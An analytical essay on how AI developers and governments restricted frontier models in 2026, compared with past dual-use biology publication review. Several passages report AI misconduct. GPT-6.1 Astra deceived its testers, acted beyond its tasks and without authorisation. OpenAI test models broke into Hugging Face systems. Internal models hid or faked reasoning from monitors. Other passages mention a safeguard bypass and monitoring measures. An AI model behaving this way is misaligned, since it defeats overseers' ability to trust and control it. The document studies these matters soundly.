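On Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government placed export controls on both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, barring foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality that quickly, so it suspended both models for everyone.

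The government's intervention was something of a reversal, since Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported at launch that Anthropic was deploying Mythos 5 in collaboration with the government. The order also covered more than the reported problem, a way around Fable 5's hacking safeguards. That workaround is of no use to Mythos 5 users for whom Anthropic has already lifted the safeguards, but the defenders using Mythos 5 lost access too.

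In the reported incident, Fable 5 identified several software flaws and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested other models on the same material and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If these results are correct, this particular bypass added almost no risk beyond what other models already posed.

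This account comes from Anthropic, which had good reason to present the incident as minor. DIGIT also reported the restrictions on foreign nationals and their removal, but that does not establish how serious the bypass was. The government and Amazon could check Anthropic's comparison fairly easily, since both had the report and most of the other models were commercially available.

The comparison shows that the researchers obtained nothing dangerous, but they still got past safeguards on which the whole release depended, and the next person to do so might obtain more. Anthropic wrote at the end of June that all the bypasses reported so far were minor, meaning that they unlocked only things it had blocked as a precaution. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's interim findings before the launch, which included several steps of malicious work.

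Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon for the next two weeks and trained an improved classifier, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. Anthropic says that researchers at the US government's CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after being unavailable for nearly three weeks.

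American officials had far more control over Fable 5 than over the bird flu papers. They could withdraw the model worldwide at once because one American company controlled access to it. But the tool was crude because it sorted users by nationality, when the problem was what a user could get the model to do.

### Rating a bypass

Anthropic blamed some of the trouble on the lack of any agreed way to describe how serious a bypass is. Developers could not tell which reports to deal with first, and governments had no standard for when to act. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, it began drafting a scale with four criteria. They closely resemble the questions that reviewers ask about a risky paper:

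| Criterion | A bypass is more serious if | Comparable question about a paper |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It gives users much more than existing tools and weaker models do | What is new in the result? |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many kinds of attack | No direct equivalent in the NSABB's criteria |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning it into an attack takes little skill or effort | Could someone misuse the result with little further information and easily obtained expertise? |
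| Discoverability | People can easily find the technique | Is the information already public? |

On Anthropic's evidence, the bypass in the Amazon report would score very low on capability gain, which is a test of marginal risk, and low on breadth. Anthropic did not publish ratings for the other two criteria.

Publishing a paper adds little risk if its information is already widely known, which was one argument for printing the bird flu papers. A bypass, however, is more dangerous when it is widely known, because more people can use it before the developer fixes it. The cases differ because an editor is deciding whether to release something, while a developer is deciding how urgently to fix a flaw. A description of a bypass is itself a dual-use result, so whoever finds one has to decide whether to publish it. Anthropic opened a channel for researchers to report bypasses to it privately.

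The draft scale leaves out some things that the NSABB considered. The board's 2012 criteria for bird flu research included the adequacy of available countermeasures, and its 2007 framework included benefits. Benefits matter less here, since few people need a bypass for legitimate work. Leaving out countermeasures is harder to justify, because a bypass that helps people attack software with an available fix is less urgent than one that helps them attack software nobody can repair.

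The proposal also did not say what combination of scores would justify suspending a model. Anthropic promised to begin emergency measures at once for the most severe bypasses, such as one that someone was already using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks, but such cases are easy to decide. In June, the scale would have been most useful for deciding how to respond to a bypass that seemed to do little harm but raised doubts about the safeguards, and the four criteria do not measure those doubts.

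The companies drafting the scale would have their own models rated on it, so a government might want its own assessment. Anthropic offered some help by promising to give government testers early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to tell officials quickly about serious bypasses. In 2005 the NSABB had seen the 1918 flu paper at the last minute. Government testers with early access could at least raise objections while there was time to deal with them.

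### Biologists wait longer

Anthropic restored Fable 5 for most users in July, but biologists still had limited use of it. The company had chosen to launch it with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months until the classifiers could better distinguish dangerous questions from harmless ones. The editor who published the botulinum toxin papers without the gene sequence had made a similar choice in order to publish most of the work promptly.

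On 7 August Anthropic announced a new biology classifier. It had rewritten the rules about what to block, asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier on them. In Anthropic's tests, about 85% fewer biology conversations switched to a weaker model. People could now get Fable 5's help with laboratory results, symptoms and schoolwork, and doctors could use it for more of their clinical work.

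The change mostly helped people whose questions were harmless. Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic had checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but did not say how many it missed. Outsiders could therefore see how the change helped users, but not whether it made misuse easier.

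The people who could do most with the withheld abilities were therefore among the last to get them. The reason is that making a medicine or a live vaccine can look very similar to making a weapon, and Anthropic noted that a hostile group could describe its project as ordinary research. A classifier given only the questions cannot always distinguish the two, so Anthropic needed to know who was asking.

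Anthropic set up an access programme for biologists, the Life Sciences Verification Program, with the US government. *Expanding support for scientists* announced in August that the first participants had enrolled, while other biologists and chemists still had to use Opus models. The programme gives approved users Mythos with safeguards suited to professional research and keeps the model's other safeguards in place. By the time Mythos 5.2 came out in November, life scientists could apply. The published descriptions do not include how many had been accepted or how long a decision took, which may matter to scientists as much as the rules.

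### The 5.1 and 5.2 versions

Anthropic kept the two forms when it updated the model. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that programmers using the Claude Code tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the hacking safeguards than with Fable 5. This was partly because Fable 5.1 would now help anyone look for software flaws, though it still would not help exploit them.

In the Amazon report, most of what Fable 5 did was find flaws. That ability had appeared without authorisation before a worldwide suspension, yet within a few months Anthropic decided to offer it to the public. The decision fits Anthropic's argument that the ability was not very dangerous because weaker models already had it. It also suggests that the June classifier, which had made ordinary programming harder, protected against little danger. However, Fable 5.1 still passed requests for attack code to Opus models.

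Only American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at first, although Anthropic said it was working with the government to include others. The Glasswing members joined the Cyber Verification Program in October, and every level of the programme includes Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Members normally have to let Anthropic keep their data to monitor for misuse, but Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards* allows exceptions for organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos.

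In the 5.2 versions, released in November, the safeguards made almost no difference on a test of scientific work with computers. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2, the public form, and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. For hacking and protein design, where the restrictions matter most, Anthropic published only the scores of Mythos 5.2, so the figures do not show how much the public form loses there.

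The same results suggest that sending risky questions to a weaker model becomes less effective as the weaker models improve. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic's ordinary range, scored 67.6% on one of the hacking tests, against 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. It also beat Mythos 5.1 at protein design, by 82.6% to 79.1%. An up-to-date Opus model without safeguards would therefore be a poor substitute for a redaction. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1, it sent the blocked hacking tasks to Opus 4.8 but the biology tasks to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic also put safeguards on the public version of Opus 5.5 that block most hacking work, and security teams must apply through the same programme as for Mythos to have them relaxed.

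## GPT-6.1 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and the cryptography findings of 2026

Anthropic gave Fable 5 safeguards to stop people from misusing it, whereas OpenAI held back a model in September 2026 because of the model's own behavior. Over the next ten weeks, Google gave its newest model to security teams 13 days before everyone else, and Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they were withholding weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret.

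### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), the new model would have carried out more complex tasks with less human help in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

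The Wall Street Journal had reported that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks (summarised in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short in three areas: keeping to the scope of a task, acting only with authorisation, and reporting openly what it had done. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior*, calls these the core requirements for an agent that works with less human oversight. OpenAI had planned to sell the ability to work with less oversight as the model's main improvement.

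Papers have no close counterpart to this kind of fault. A paper can be wrong or dangerous, but it does nothing until somebody uses it, so the NSABB's reviewers always thought about a hostile or careless reader. With a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, an honest customer who asked for something harmless may set off the harm.

Most measures that editors and AI companies use against misuse are therefore not much help. Vetting customers doesn't show whether the model will exceed their instructions. Blocking dangerous topics doesn't work well either, because a model can mislead its user about any task. The marginal-risk argument is also weaker, because a second unreliable agent will cause its own accidents even if attackers gain little from it when they can already get an equally capable model elsewhere.

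The nearest parallel in the bird flu dispute is the virus, which could have escaped from a laboratory whether or not a journal published the paper. Preventing an escape depended on biosafety rules and laboratory containment, and very little on editors.

Unlike an editor, a developer can change the model's behaviour and try again. *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception* (Davis, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would investigate the failures, strengthen its monitoring and keep using the same base model for research. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The release shows that the new model satisfied OpenAI, but it is weaker evidence that the faults were gone, because a model that can mislead researchers may also behave better in tests than in ordinary use.

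### The dispute over internal use

When a company shelves a model, its staff can still run it. This became a public issue on 24 November, when *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described debates inside the two companies. More than two dozen sources told Mills that both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills also reported that these models had been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed anyone could release them safely.

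Some sources thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. An intermediate proposal was to keep future frontier models inside the companies and perhaps sell products built with them for science, mathematics and business.

Keeping a model internal helps, because criminals can't use it unless they steal it or break in, and fewer copies of it are running. But Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes how it uses its own models. OpenAI's experience supports this, since its test models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, before any customer had access to them.

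Both companies had already started to act on the same reasoning. Anthropic had reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting its staff use it widely. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before internal use. It also isolated the model more strictly, encrypted saved versions, and monitored everything the model did, including its written reasoning. Anthropic also told Mills that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to make time for more security work.

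These checks are only as reliable as the tests behind them, and Mills's sources worried about those tests. They said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Because the sources are unnamed, outsiders can't judge how typical this behaviour is. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements, which could slow its releases.

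Restricting a model to internal use also makes outside review harder. Customers and independent researchers can find problems in a model on sale that its developer missed. A company that keeps its strongest model to itself loses most of that help, while its staff keep using the model for research, possibly including research on the next model. Some employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. A rule against public release would not remove that temptation if the model was valuable inside the company.

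### Google's cyber models and the 13 days

Google's reason for holding back was closer to Anthropic's with Mythos Preview. It wanted defenders to have strong hacking skills before attackers did. Google first held back a small specialised model in July, and by the end of September it was restricting its flagship.

| Model | Announced | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | 21 July 2026 | Governments and trusted partners |
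| Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | 2 September 2026 | Members of Google's Fairwind Program |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | Vetted cyber defenders, then everyone from 13 October |

The first of these was a version of Gemini 3.5 Flash that Google had tuned to find software flaws, check whether they were exploitable and write fixes. Partners reached it through CodeMender, Google's tool for securing code. According to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026), Google published neither its criteria for choosing partners nor a date for general release.

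Google's own figures suggest that the July restriction withheld a fairly small advantage. In a test on Chrome's JavaScript engine, the cyber version found 55 confirmed flaws, compared with 47 for the ordinary Gemini 3.5 Flash and 36 for Claude Opus 4.6. This was a single test of finding flaws, which an attacker would also have to exploit. TechRepublic adds that Google had not published the model's false-alarm rate or how often developers accepted its repairs.

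In September Google set up the Fairwind Program and gave its members its next cyber model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, while releasing the ordinary Gemini 3.8 Flash more widely (SC Media, *Google launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber*). Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, describes the aim as giving defenders an "adaptation window" before attackers can use the new capabilities. This time Google said it would prioritize governments, operators of critical infrastructure, and companies whose software many others depend on. Other Google Cloud customers could use CodeMender with public models.

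Fairwind had more than 650 partners at launch, over three times as many as Anthropic's Project Glasswing had reached by June. With so many partners, leaks were a risk, as they had been for Glasswing, and Google tried to limit that risk through its terms. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* says that the company runs background checks on applicants, and that partners may give access only to their own security teams, must track how those employees use the model, and may not pass access on.

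**What happened between 30 September and 13 October**

When Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, it said it would withhold the model from the public for now (AFP, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Cyber defenders got it first, without its guardrails on hacking (Zorz, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, 2026). Paying API customers and Google AI Ultra subscribers were next, but Kanchwala found no confirmed date for a general launch (*Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*). Thirteen days later, Kavukcuoglu announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026).

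It is unclear what Google did or learned in those 13 days. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has sections on independent outside testing, on how well the hacking safeguards withstood attack, and on Fairwind as a form of trusted access. Finishing that kind of testing would be a good reason to wait. But the report's date doesn't show which tests, if any, took place after defenders got the model, or whether a bad result would have postponed the public release.

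Thirteen days was too short for much repair work. Google said that Argon had found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals around the world (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). After the software's maker writes a patch, every hospital still has to install it, and Glasswing had already shown that repairs can lag months behind discoveries. If Google's purpose was to give defenders a head start, the delay could have achieved very little. It makes more sense as a short staged release, in which Google could watch a limited group use the model before opening it to everyone.

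The difference in guardrails probably matters more than the 13 days. Google offered Argon without its hacking guardrails only to vetted defenders, much as Anthropic offers Mythos alongside Fable. In late November, four months after it first limited Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, Google DeepMind still described its specialised Gemini models for cyber as exclusive to a set of Fairwind partners.

### The lattice papers

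On 30 November Anthropic published mathematical results about lattice cryptography, a leading way to protect data against future quantum computers. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that the company obtained them with Claude models it was withholding from release. One result was a theoretical quantum attack on some lattice systems, and others strengthened the case for trusting a different kind.

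Before publication, Anthropic shared the work on 16 November with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), an outside group of experts. The group published its assessment on the same day as the papers. According to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026), the group was newly formed and had 21 members.

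CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the attack poses no practical danger to the current US standards, because it would need far more computation than earlier attacks that are already impractical. The group expected others to improve the attack but did not know whether this would reduce the computation needed to break the standards. It advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they could support, and design their systems so that they could quickly replace one method with another. It also wanted standards bodies to approve methods with more varied mathematical foundations.

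This was a useful form of publication review. The reviewers had not done the research, and they gave readers an expert judgment when the papers might have caused alarm, after days of rumours about a "bombshell" discovery. The review took two weeks, compared with five and a half for the NSABB's first review of the bird flu papers. But CIRG had an easier question, because nobody could use the attack in the near term and publication would help other cryptographers look for improvements before the new standards were in use everywhere. The review is therefore weak evidence of how such a panel would handle a result that threatened systems people already rely on.

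### The findings that Anthropic and OpenAI kept back

Within days, the two companies were publicly dealing with such a case. On 2 December three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA's own notice that day described the discoveries as "a significant threat" to systems that keep sensitive information safe. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. A threat can be significant without being immediate, but readers had no details from which to judge how worried to be.

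The companies gave more details on 5 December in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the US government. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They were not an immediate threat to the public, did not affect the new US standards for resisting quantum computers, and had nothing to do with the lattice papers.

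The companies had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery, and they did not name any affected algorithm. They were also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They were therefore withholding both a research result and the capability to produce more like it, which a journal editor could not have done.

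The known reviewers of these findings were government officials. Anthropic and OpenAI say they consulted the government closely "on what to disclose and when". VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that both companies had told the NSA and CAISI about their progress in private conversations that began in the summer, and that Google had done so to a lesser extent. Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, also said he had been "briefed on something". Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that Prince told organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two methods that protect web traffic and online banking, could be at risk.

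The public could act on this warning without knowing the details because replacement cryptographic methods already exist. On 2 December eight large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, urged everyone to switch as soon as possible. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned. With botulinum toxin type H, doctors learned that a new toxin existed, but laboratories could not build a test for it without the details.

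A weakness of the arrangement is that outsiders cannot check it. Two companies found weaknesses independently and the government took them seriously, which is decent evidence that the findings are real. But the joint statement includes no hash like the ones Anthropic published for unrepaired software flaws, and it sets no condition for publishing the methods. The move to new standards would be a natural condition, but someone would have to decide how much of the internet must switch before the methods are published.

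### The reported pause and the case against it

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had gone further and asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Faisal (2026) wrote in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the agency had made the request some weeks earlier and wanted any further work confined to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. VandeHei also reported a request from the administration, and wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work and build on it.

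The NSA denied on 8 December that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Anthropic and OpenAI announced no pause in their joint statement. They defended testing their models' cryptographic abilities before release, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

For support they cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, separates caution about disclosing a discovery from slowing down discovery itself. She favours the first, especially when defenders need time to assess a threat and respond to it. She opposes the second because people trust a cryptographic system only after many experts have tried and failed to break it. She adds that nobody can assume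 mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so a pause by legitimate researchers would not stop hostile ones. (Goldwasser also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article discloses.)

The events of 2026 support her last point. If two companies independently found weaknesses within a few months, a third may well do the same. Her argument is strongest against an open-ended halt, which would leave defenders ignorant of flaws that an adversary might find anyway.

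The argument is less convincing against a short pause. Her article does not discuss theft, and an adversary cannot steal a method that nobody has worked out yet. VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could if they used enough computing power. Delaying that last step while organisations replace the vulnerable systems might do defenders little harm, because they already know what to replace. But even Anthropic and OpenAI need until 2027 to finish, so a pause long enough to protect most other organisations would probably not be short.

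The bird flu researchers at least published the scope and initial length of their 2012 moratorium, whereas the request that the NSA is said to have made has no published terms. VandeHei reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than people realise and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, which he likens to "a secret regulatory regime". He calls the government's work on cryptography "smart, proactive thinking". That may be fair, but a company or researcher has little chance to challenge a secret decision, and other developers cannot learn from it what the government considers too dangerous.

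## The criteria compared: what reviewers and AI companies weighed

Scientists and developers who know the criteria for withholding research or a model can predict a decision and argue with it. The reviewers and AI companies that made the main decisions mostly weighed the same few factors, though some explained their reasoning much more fully than others.

| Criterion | Bird flu papers, 2011–12 | Type H toxin, 2013 | GPT-2, 2019 | Mythos Preview, 2026 | Cryptography findings, 2026 |
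|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm | A possible pandemic | Poisoning that antitoxin might not treat | Cheaper fake news, spam and abuse | Break-ins through widely used software | Exposure of private messages and payments |
| Gain over what was available | Disputed, since the methods were well known | Large if the toxin was new | Small by November | Large in April, smaller once GPT-5.5 was on sale | Apparently large |
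| Value to defenders | Possible help with surveillance | Needed for a diagnostic test | Some help in training detectors | High | High, but a bare warning was enough to act on |
| Countermeasure | Uncertain | Already in the stockpile, but untested | A detector with about 95% accuracy | A patch for each flaw, often slow to arrive | Newer cryptographic standards |
| Restricted sharing | Officials could not arrange it | Nobody arranged it for the sequence | Four research partners | About 50 organisations at first | The US government and a few others |
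| Can release be undone? | No | No | No, once the weights are out | Mostly, since the model stays on a server | No |
| Who decided | Authors and journals, on government advice | The authors and the journal | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, after consulting the government |

The severity of the possible harm only partly explains decisions to withhold work. *Science* and *Nature* published the work on the 1918 flu virus in full, while OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months because it feared people would use the model to write fake news and spam.

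The value to defenders led to opposite decisions in different cases. It was a reason to publish the bird flu papers, because the people who might use them were scattered across many countries and nobody could list them. With Mythos Preview it was a reason for restricted sharing, because Anthropic could name organisations whose repairs would protect many others. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* makes the same kind of argument, describing a "defender's window", a brief period when AI may give defenders an advantage.

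The most important criterion seems to have been whether restricted sharing was workable. Several NSABB members would have preferred controlled access in 2012 but voted to publish because no system for it existed. Anthropic already had one, since it could give or refuse access to its own servers. Because a hosted model is easy to restrict, a company may also do so when the danger is modest, as Google perhaps did with its first cyber model.

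### What the companies' own rules require

Three AI companies have written policies that say when a model is dangerous enough to need special treatment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on 2 December. It has four thresholds:

- The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons.
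- It can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones.
- People rely on it so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
- It can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large research teams, which for now Anthropic tests only for AI research.

The policy in force in December 2026 still has no threshold for hacking, so, like the April version, it would not have required Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview.

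Crossing a threshold doesn't normally mean withholding the model. When the threshold concerns known weapons, Anthropic plans to use classifiers, exemptions for trusted users and protection against theft of the weights. These measures would allow a partial release, and the handling of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 looks much like one.

The first version of the policy was stricter. It committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Since February 2026, the company has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace.

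Anthropic still promises to delay in certain cases, including when it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the research-automation threshold and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Promising a delay is sensible then, because a delay works best when nobody else can release such a model. But Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether this case applies.

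Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, and version 2 required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified those safeguards.

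OpenAI soon had to apply the upper level. In August, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company was revising the framework as its Astra model approached the Critical threshold for hacking, and that new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model to reach the threshold. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month.

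OpenAI had said in Version 2 that it would update the framework before it had such a model, so the revision was expected. But it was rewriting its rules for Critical models when it already had a candidate to release, which is a bad time to decide how strict those rules should be.

The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, uses "critical capability levels" for dangers including weapons, hacking, manipulation and automated AI research. When a model reaches one of these levels, Google prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. An internal body must accept the safety case before general release. Like the other two policies, the framework leaves much to the company's own judgment.

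**Fixed and moving baselines**

The policies define "new" more carefully than most publication reviews do. For biological threats, OpenAI compares a novice using the model with a novice using the tools available in 2021. The example baseline in Anthropic's threshold for new weapons is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. With a fixed baseline, a developer cannot call a dangerous model harmless just because last month's model was nearly as dangerous.

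Both companies also let marginal risk influence their decisions. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only if that would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve a Risk Report if marginal risk is a major factor in a decision to go ahead.

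The companies differ more on benefits. Anthropic's policy requires its Risk Reports to explain whether its models' benefits justify their risks. OpenAI's advisers judge safeguards by the model's capability, the associated dangers, how well the safeguards work and the risk from other companies' models. That list does not include value to defenders, although OpenAI has said separately that models like Astra should help defenders find flaws before attackers do.

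### US rules on risky biology since 2024

American biologists also got new rules, but these were mainly about whether to do an experiment. In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a policy to replace the earlier ones on dual-use research and enhanced pathogens. It covered two categories of research. The first was dual-use research of concern, with a longer list of pathogens and toxins than before. The second was work that could make a pathogen with pandemic potential more dangerous, which needed review by the funding department as well as the researchers' institution. Plans for reducing the risks could include how to communicate the results.

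The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that required officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order also required agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", broadly meaning work that makes a pathogen or toxin more harmful or more transmissible and could have serious consequences for society. Researchers who broke the new terms could lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years.

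The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement. Universities still had a policy that the White House had ordered officials to replace, and a suspension whose scope the funding agencies had to interpret.

Neither document gave officials a new power to stop an unclassified paper. Under the order's definition, the ferret experiments of 2011 would probably have lost their funding before there were results to publish. Withdrawing funding is more restrictive than redacting a paper, and it avoids having to decide who may read the full version. Like the earlier rules, the order would not have covered the privately funded horsepox project. It asked for a strategy on research without federal funding but set no rule for it.

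AI companies have no close equivalent to this kind of early review. OpenAI's rule for Critical models comes nearest, since it applies during development.

### The NSABB's questions applied to Mythos Preview

The board's 2007 questions were meant for biology papers, but most of them also make sense for an AI model. A reviewer could have asked them about Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026.

**What is new?** The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help, a substantial advance over anything then on sale.

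Someone could misuse the model as it stands if they had access to it without safeguards. Misusing a paper takes a skilled reader, but this model could do much of the skilled work itself. The main doubt is whether it would work against well-defended targets, which AISI did not test.

**How soon?** At once, whereas the NSABB's majority had seen no near-term danger in the bird flu papers.

**What would defenders gain, and how soon?** Defenders could find the same flaws before attackers did. Anthropic's partners were already using the model, so this benefit was not just a prediction. But the reviewer could not have known how slowly maintainers would patch the flaws the model found.

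**Adequate countermeasures** were one of the board's 2012 criteria for bird flu research. An unknown flaw by definition had no fix, and Anthropic did not yet have strong enough safeguards for the model.

Under the 2007 framework, the answers favour limited distribution combined with a delay until some condition is met, which is roughly what Anthropic did. Full release would have helped attackers immediately, while complete secrecy would have prevented the model's use in defence. Changing the content, by blocking hacking requests, would have been the least restrictive option, but Anthropic said this was not ready in April. Anthropic released Fable 5 when it thought the blocking was ready.

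Dual-use publication review is much less helpful with the details. Its criteria allow sharing with people who need the full result, but they don't specify how many should get it or how to choose between a bank and a hospital. They include no test for when the safeguards are good enough, and no unit for comparing a faster repair in one program with a break-in somewhere else.

The framework also assumes that reviewers judge one result at one time. By May, GPT-5.5 was on general sale with similar hacking ability, so the answer to "what is new?" had changed. Since GPT-5.5 had guardrails, there was still a reason not to sell Mythos Preview without them, but less reason to withhold a version that had them. A reviewer of models would need to ask the questions again every few weeks, whereas the NSABB took five and a half weeks to answer them once.

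OpenAI's policy is more useful than the NSABB's questions for assessing faults in a model's own behaviour, such as those reported in GPT-6.1 Astra, because it separately lists safeguards against a misaligned model. These include evidence that the model follows instructions and shows few signs of deception.

### Who decides

The NSABB's members had no product to sell, and they could disagree in public. But they could only advise, they depended on officials for witnesses and intelligence, and some received money from NIH, which had funded the research.

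A company's staff can test the model for months, retrain it and read records that no outsider sees. The company also earns money by releasing the model. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can accept or reject, and a board committee oversees those decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, except where the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it.

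AI companies do not always put profit first. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers six weeks very substantial because American competitors are rarely more than a few months apart.

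Anthropic chose to make these pauses. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, even if its policy does not require it. It is also free to end such a pause when it chooses. The announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, which gave outside shareholders an interest in how long any pause lasts.

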